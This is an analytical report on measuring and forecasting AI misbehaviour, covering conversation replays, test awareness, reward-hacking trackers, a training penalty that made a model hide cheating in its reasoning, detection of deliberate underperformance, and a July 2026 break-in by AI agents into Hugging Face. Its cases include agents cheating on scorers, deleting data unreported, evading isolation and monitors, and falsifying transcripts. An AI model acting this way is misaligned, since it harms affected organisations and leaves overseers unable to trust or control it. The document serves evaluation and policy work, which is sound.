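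The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they couldn't afford to check. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a little luck in the test can also change the forecast a lot. If the highest probability in the worked example had been 3 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 370. (Fitting ten points instead of two softens this effect.)

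Measuring small elicitation probabilities can also take thousands of answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by altering a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often. They sample answers from the copy, then weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original would find no harmful ones 95% of the time. However, the estimate will probably be too low if the copy rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives.

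### Replaying past conversations

Jones and colleagues had to decide which behaviour to look for and write prompts to provoke it. OpenAI instead uses past ChatGPT conversations. It removes users' identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by grading real conversations in the same way.

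OpenAI published its first research on this method in December 2025. According to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would increase very significantly, and the company piloted the method on GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In June, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported a much larger check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations to compare forecasts with actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts after release but before looking at the actual rates.

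The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
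| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts for three models had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts anticipated a tripling in lying about tools. They also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

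The replays predicted changes in misbehaviour better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. This makes sense, because the difficult prompts aren't meant to represent ordinary use.

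Assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model was about as accurate as using the replays. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat this assumption, but the data didn't support it. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score was no better. They were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the replays, because it includes only cases in which assuming no change was sure to be wrong by at least that much. These are also the cases that matter most, but nobody can identify them before release.

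Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. When Williams and colleagues removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since improved the software, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts the median error from this source at a factor of 1.2. That figure comes from using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, so it tests the simulation and not the forecast for a new model. Because the software had changed, OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. An auditor could avoid this problem by asking a company to keep its old software running until it has checked the forecasts made with that software.

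Outside auditors don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still low enough to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare. But OpenAI cautions that chats people volunteered may not represent more sensitive uses.

### Misbehaviour that the forecasts miss

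OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The replays therefore measure everyday misbehaviour well, but a catastrophic failure could easily be too rare for them to detect.

The graders also look for a fixed list of behaviours. To find new ones, OpenAI runs an automated search through the replies. Williams and colleagues say this search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the search finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. The main evidence for that assumption is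 calculator hacking, a single and fairly common behaviour.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's forecasts don't cover people who search for weaknesses. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "release" prompts from the same pool, and no simulated user learned from a failed attempt. OpenAI replays what users typed to an older model. It leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, any of which someone planning an attack could choose.

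An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, even without learning anything from failed attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of automated attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it was reading. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once within 330 attempts. At the earlier rate of 96.23%, the number is about 18. The improvement is large, but a computer program can easily make 330 attempts. OpenAI also tests with attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. These tests are a better guide to deliberate misuse than a forecast based on ordinary users.

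### Models that recognise a test

Any of these forecasts can be too low if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the share of test answers in which a model showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

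Replaying real conversations helps because the replays don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional test.

The advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with the new model and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while another model simulated the outside systems the tasks relied on. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for Sol, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

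OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This is reassuring only if models say so when they suspect a test. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitor read to identify misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning, and training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour.

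Neither model took an action that the monitor judged to be part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, finding no such actions in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, even if Astra behaved exactly as it would in real use.

Apollo Research's tests of Astra had the same problem. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

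Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra attacked such targets in two of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. However, the institute noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems.

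## Cheating rates in AI models, and a training run that made them misleading

AI models often take shortcuts that their instructions forbid. A model told to fix a program may rewrite the tests that check its work, or search the internet for a published answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models can learn it in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards them for results, because a shortcut that the grader doesn't detect gets as much reward as a legitimate solution.

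A catastrophic failure could be too rare to appear in a million replayed conversations, but many models cheat often enough that a few hundred test runs can measure the rate. Researchers treat that rate as an early sign of more dangerous conduct, such as disabling a safeguard or sabotaging research. They assume that small and large misconduct share causes. Cawley (2026) put that assumption in a headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Safety managers assumed something similar when they read the accident triangle to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones.

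### Evidence for and against a shared cause

The case for a shared cause rests mainly on training experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model made-up documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, where the cheats worked. Around the time its rate of successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, it also began to behave worse on all six of their tests for other misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarises several such experiments, lists sabotage and cooperation with malicious users among the results. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns something general about how to behave, as well as a trick for one kind of task.

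Anthropic published similar findings in August 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents also grew out of attempts to fool an automatic scorer.

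But one of MacDiarmid and colleagues' successful remedies is evidence against using the cheating rate as an indicator. They told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, and it went on cheating but showed much less of the other misconduct. Two models with the same cheating rate can therefore pose very different dangers, depending on what each learned from being rewarded for cheating.

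Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing the original result. Black and colleagues (2026), at Britain's AI Security Institute, trained openly available models that cheated consistently but misbehaved less consistently in other ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, reinforcement learning without the made-up documents produced a model that cheated but didn't behave much worse in general. The documents may have contributed to Anthropic's result, or the effect may depend on the model.

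Cheating rates also depend on the task. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes experiments in which older models from OpenAI and Google played chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest option, and more as that option became less favourable. A model's cheating rate could therefore fall simply because it had become good enough to do the test tasks honestly, and it might still cheat on tasks that were too hard for it.

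Together, these experiments are a good reason to investigate a rise in a model's cheating during training. They offer much less support for treating a low cheating rate as evidence of safety.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. The rates fall under loss of control, one of the tracker's four categories of catastrophic risk. Each model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by itself, in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times.

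A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In a run Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of the 25 scenarios, then averages those shares.

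| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The large differences are real, but the order of the leading models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. In the first case, the developer could look for a specific weakness and fix it. Gray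 Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help distinguish these cases.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't make it 80 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes from cheating is

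tasks × cheating rate × chance that a cheat causes a catastrophe

and the tracker measures only the cheating rate. Suppose a very capable model cheats in 0.8% of tasks and each cheat has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe. A weaker model cheats in 62.8% of tasks, but each cheat has only a 1 in a billion chance. Over a billion tasks, the capable model would cause 0.8 catastrophes on average and the weaker one 0.63.

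These chances are invented, because nobody has calculated conditional probabilities for cheating as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for near-accidents. But the concern that more capable models could do more damage with each cheat is realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and more harmful when they work.

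Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may also be far too low for agents working in groups, such as the thousands a company might run together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

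### Counting cheats depends on looking for them

Measured cheating rates, like airlines' incident counts, depend partly on how hard people look. The US standards agency, NIST, warns that its figures show what its detection tool found and shouldn't be read as an absolute claim about any model. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, uses an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

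Audits can miss a lot of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted hacking exercises. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of successful runs in the new audit involved cheating. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so the fairer comparison is with all runs. Models passed 41.5% of runs but solved only 26.1% honestly, so they passed about 15% of all runs by cheating, roughly 50 times NIST's figure. Some of the difference may come from testing different models.

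Telling the models not to cheat and listing in detail what was forbidden reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's software. An auditor who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Another approach is to plant shortcuts in tasks and use software to detect when a model takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of coding tasks because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The method reliably counts how often models take the planted shortcuts, but it can't measure how often they take other ones.

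### Google's accidental penalty

Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful way to catch cheating because models often describe the cheating there. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. The models often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving.

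In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, that made a model less open. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty either by cheating less or by writing less about cheating. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

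| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| How often terms related to cheating appeared | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last row is a share of cheats, not of all tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model secretly cheated on 36.4% of its work. The 61% is a fall in the use of certain terms, not in the number of cheats or the number the model mentioned.

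These definitions affect whether total cheating appears to have risen or fallen. Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and mentioned 89 of those cheats. If cheating rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 cheats at the end, 80 mentioned and 46 not. If the mentioned cheats instead fell by 61%, in line with the terms, only 35 of them would be left. Since these would be 63.6% of the total, the total would be about 54, so cheating would have almost halved.

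The first answer is more likely, because the suspicious features come from the solutions, while the penalty on the reasoning gave the model a direct incentive to avoid the terms. Some honest solutions may share those features, so the true rise could differ from 26%. But anyone who tracked cheating by the terms would have seen a large apparent improvement while the model was probably cheating more.

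The penalty also made the reasoning less useful for catching cheats. A monitor that caught every cheat the model mentioned, and no others, would have caught 89% of cheats at the start of the run and 64% at the end. Ten caught cheats would have meant about 11 actual cheats at the start but 16 at the end. An auditor who relied on the catch rate measured before the run would therefore have underestimated the cheating after it.

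Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, and the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although a single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

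OpenAI had deliberately produced the same pattern in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor read its reasoning and found an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

In both cases the penalty affected the evidence of cheating, much as BP's bonus for low injury rates may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. A developer can reduce this risk by using the reasoning only for monitoring and hiding it from the grader, the system or person that assigns rewards and penalties. An auditor should therefore ask whether the grader had access to the reasoning during training. If it did, a fall in admitted cheating is weak evidence that cheating itself fell.

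Keeping the reasoning out of training doesn't guarantee it will stay informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although the evidence came largely from tests that instructed them to try. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this at release because the relevant test didn't exist. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said that readable reasoning "has no good substitute now".

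### The same work for two purposes

GPT-6 Astra looks much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that OpenAI built after the July break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The tasks were so hard that a greater ability to succeed honestly is unlikely to explain Astra's result. But the test covers only one kind of misconduct, which OpenAI already knew about.

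Comparing a model's performance on matched tasks could expose a less visible kind of cheating, in which the model does poor work and presents it as its best. Suppose a developer gives a model similar coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The model completes 30% of the graded items under the safety framing and 40% under the capabilities framing. When it fails at the safety work, it sometimes blames obstacles that don't exist.

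A monitor that reads a single piece of work has to judge whether an obstacle is real, and a believable excuse may fool it. The matched comparison doesn't require that judgment, because an item left unfinished over an invented obstacle lowers the model's score under the safety framing however convincing the explanation is. To close the gap between its safety and capabilities scores, the model would have to complete more of the safety work or do worse on the capabilities work, and developers watch capabilities scores closely.

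The comparison also helps to separate reluctance from lack of skill, because similar tasks need similar skills. If the safety versions are simply harder, an earlier model should also do worse on them, so the developer can check by giving it both sets. Because the comparison uses ordinary completion rates, it doesn't need millions of runs. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, about 280 graded items under each framing would be enough to distinguish a 30% completion rate from a 40% one. More would be needed if success on one item makes success on another more likely.

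Poor results under one framing wouldn't prove that a model has dangerous aims. Some safety research involves tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and a model trained to avoid harm might reasonably refuse to help. An open refusal would also lower the completion rate, so an auditor would have to check whether the model disclosed that it was holding back. Holding back secretly is more dangerous than refusing openly, because it could lead researchers to conclude that a promising safety method had failed.

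A model that recognised the comparison as a test could still hide a gap by working equally hard under both framings. Training could make this measure misleading too, if a developer rewarded a model for showing no gap on a fixed set of tasks and the model learned to recognise them. Using new tasks for each model would make them harder to recognise. Developers could also run the comparison on versions of a model saved throughout training, and investigate a growing gap before release.

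## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents, and the reporting of AI incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of these joined the attack.

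The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but no injuries are known. The break-in is a precursor event for a worse disaster, in which AI agents escape human control and cause mass harm. The agents got past several of the barriers to such a disaster, but nobody has a risk model for estimating how close they came to causing one, as there is for nuclear plants.

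### Which barriers failed

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

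The isolation failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service. They used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it applies to its products, to measure the models' full ability. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

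OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning, covered many of its training runs but not these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitoring may not catch the next incident as early, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

Hugging Face couldn't keep the agents out, but KQED reports that it detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI reports that the agents didn't affect its customers' data. Some agents refused to join in, but their refusals offered little protection, because hundreds of others carried on and nobody at OpenAI heard about the attack from the agents. Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six cases of agents even considering alerting a human.

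### The earlier signs

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had seen several precursors in the preceding six weeks.

| Date | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and got onto the internet without permission | One team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | Probed the research network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
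| 4–5 July | Crashed the shared service after gaining administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July |

On 27 June the responders identified the message board. People at OpenAI investigated a precursor on the right hazard pathway and still let the test continue, whereas at Texas City nobody was reviewing the records of the overfilled tower. More detection would not have helped without a rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts, and responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

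OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that unauthorised communication and probing of its systems had both become more common as training progressed. Those rates could have served as leading indicators, but OpenAI calculated them only after the break-in.

On 19 July agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. In one test they gained control of the machine they were running on and spread to others connected to it. In a separate test, agents based on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind, used it to regain administrator access, and reached a cluster of research computers. OpenAI says these actions didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, but they set off the alert that led the company to discover its role in that attack. They are also a reason not to treat such incidents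 as independent, since one group of agents can leave behind material that helps a later group gain access.

### More danger or more looking

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

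Anthropic's count of such break-ins rose from zero to three in two days because people looked for them, although the danger had not changed. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six belonged to the same incident. If Anthropic had read a random tenth of the runs and recognised every break-in among them, it would still have had a 53% chance of finding none (0.9^6 = 0.53).

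The number of incidents a company finds is roughly

incidents that happened × share of records reviewed × share of those incidents that reviewers recognise

Suppose a company has 40 incidents in one year, reviews a tenth of its records and recognises half of the incidents in them, so it finds two. The next year it has only 20 incidents, but it reviews 80% of its records and recognises three-quarters of the incidents in them, so it finds 12. Its published count has risen sixfold even though the true number has halved. Airlines' incident counts can mislead in the same way when careful airlines report more.

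An auditor who knows the detection effort can correct each year's count by dividing by it. This gives an estimate of 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 40 incidents in the first year and 12 ÷ (0.8 × 0.75) = 20 in the second. But the first estimate is very uncertain, because a count of two is compatible with anything from about 5 to 144 incidents. The company could do better by keeping its old records and searching both years with the same tools. The years would then be comparable even if the tools miss some incidents, provided they miss about the same share each year.

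The share of incidents that reviewers recognise is the hardest number to obtain. A company could plant fake incidents in its records and see how many its monitors catch, but the fakes will resemble incidents somebody has already thought of. Agents can also tamper with the records. METR found that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

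OpenAI now requires monitoring in all training and tests that let its stronger models use software tools, so it will probably find more incidents even if its agents behave better. Other companies' counts could also rise if they monitor more. METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major companies before the break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

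Raw totals are also a poor measure of how serious the incidents were. The count is three for Anthropic and one, at Hugging Face, for OpenAI, but OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of cooperating agents that broke out of isolation. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had internet access by mistake and had been told that they didn't. That is fair for much of what happened, but in all four runs of the most serious incident the model eventually recognised that its target was real, and this didn't make it stop.

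### What companies must report

None of the three main sets of rules requires companies to report every event like those in the table of earlier signs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires reporting of serious incidents.

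| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident": catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, or some kinds of deception by a model | A "critical safety incident", defined in much the same way | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach |
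| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
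| Does an event without harm count? | Only deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Only in similarly narrow cases | A serious security breach counts without any injury; a near miss alone doesn't |

(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run a copy.)

KQED reported that California's law did not cover the break-in. The break-in caused no known death or injury, so the only category that might cover it is deception. That category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and METR found that agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts. A regulator could therefore argue that the break-in qualified. But the regulator would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe,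 and the law doesn't say how to measure that. The EU's rule is clearer because it names cybersecurity breaches, although it is less certain whether the rule applies to an unreleased research model.

When the deadline starts matters as much as its length. New York's 72 hours begin once the company has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that is slow to reach that conclusion therefore has longer before it must report. OpenAI's responders in June thought they were looking at a test that could safely continue, so the 72 hours would not have started.

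California could still learn about near misses from another kind of report. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York will require similar summaries. A developer could describe its near misses in these summaries, but it doesn't have to list the events behind its assessments.

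Reports to Cal OES are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only a yearly anonymised summary, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. That protects companies' secrets, but it also means outsiders won't be able to adjust the totals for how hard each company looked for incidents.

### How California is carrying out its law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats California's SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage the incident information it receives.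 Singer and colleagues also say the state will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

Their second point is more urgent. Triage matters once many reports arrive, but the present definition mostly requires deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so it would exclude most of the events from which California could learn before anyone is hurt. The law is meant to produce evidence about rare disasters, and it can't produce much under that definition.

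Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, raise a different objection, aimed at New York's law. The law covers developers according to how much money and computing power they use for training, but the danger from an agent also depends on how much freedom it has, which tools it can use and where it runs. The paper cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and use agents.

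Beginning with the frontier developers still makes sense for catastrophic risk, because they run the most capable models, often with safeguards off, and hold the transcripts. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. Reports from frontier developers would then cover a shrinking share of the danger, and the official count could fall just because incidents had moved elsewhere.

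Matias and Zhang also note that there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. Without a standard, one company might report a break-in by 700 agents as a single event, while another might report each agent's run separately.

### Should near misses be compulsory?

Anthropic's search is the best evidence for compulsory reporting of near misses. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within three days of learning what had happened at OpenAI, although the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had reported the unauthorised internet access in late May, and a regulator had passed on the warning, Anthropic and others might have checked their own tests two months sooner. Reporting the event would also have forced someone at OpenAI to decide how serious it was.

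Voluntary disclosure lets the company decide whether to report an incident. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that AI companies may not report even the incidents they identify, and cited an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". METR could examine the break-in only because OpenAI gave it access and agreed to share transcripts, and OpenAI set the dates it could study. Common Dreams quotes two experts who want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, much as air crash investigators can.

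Companies have good reason to fear the legal consequences. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

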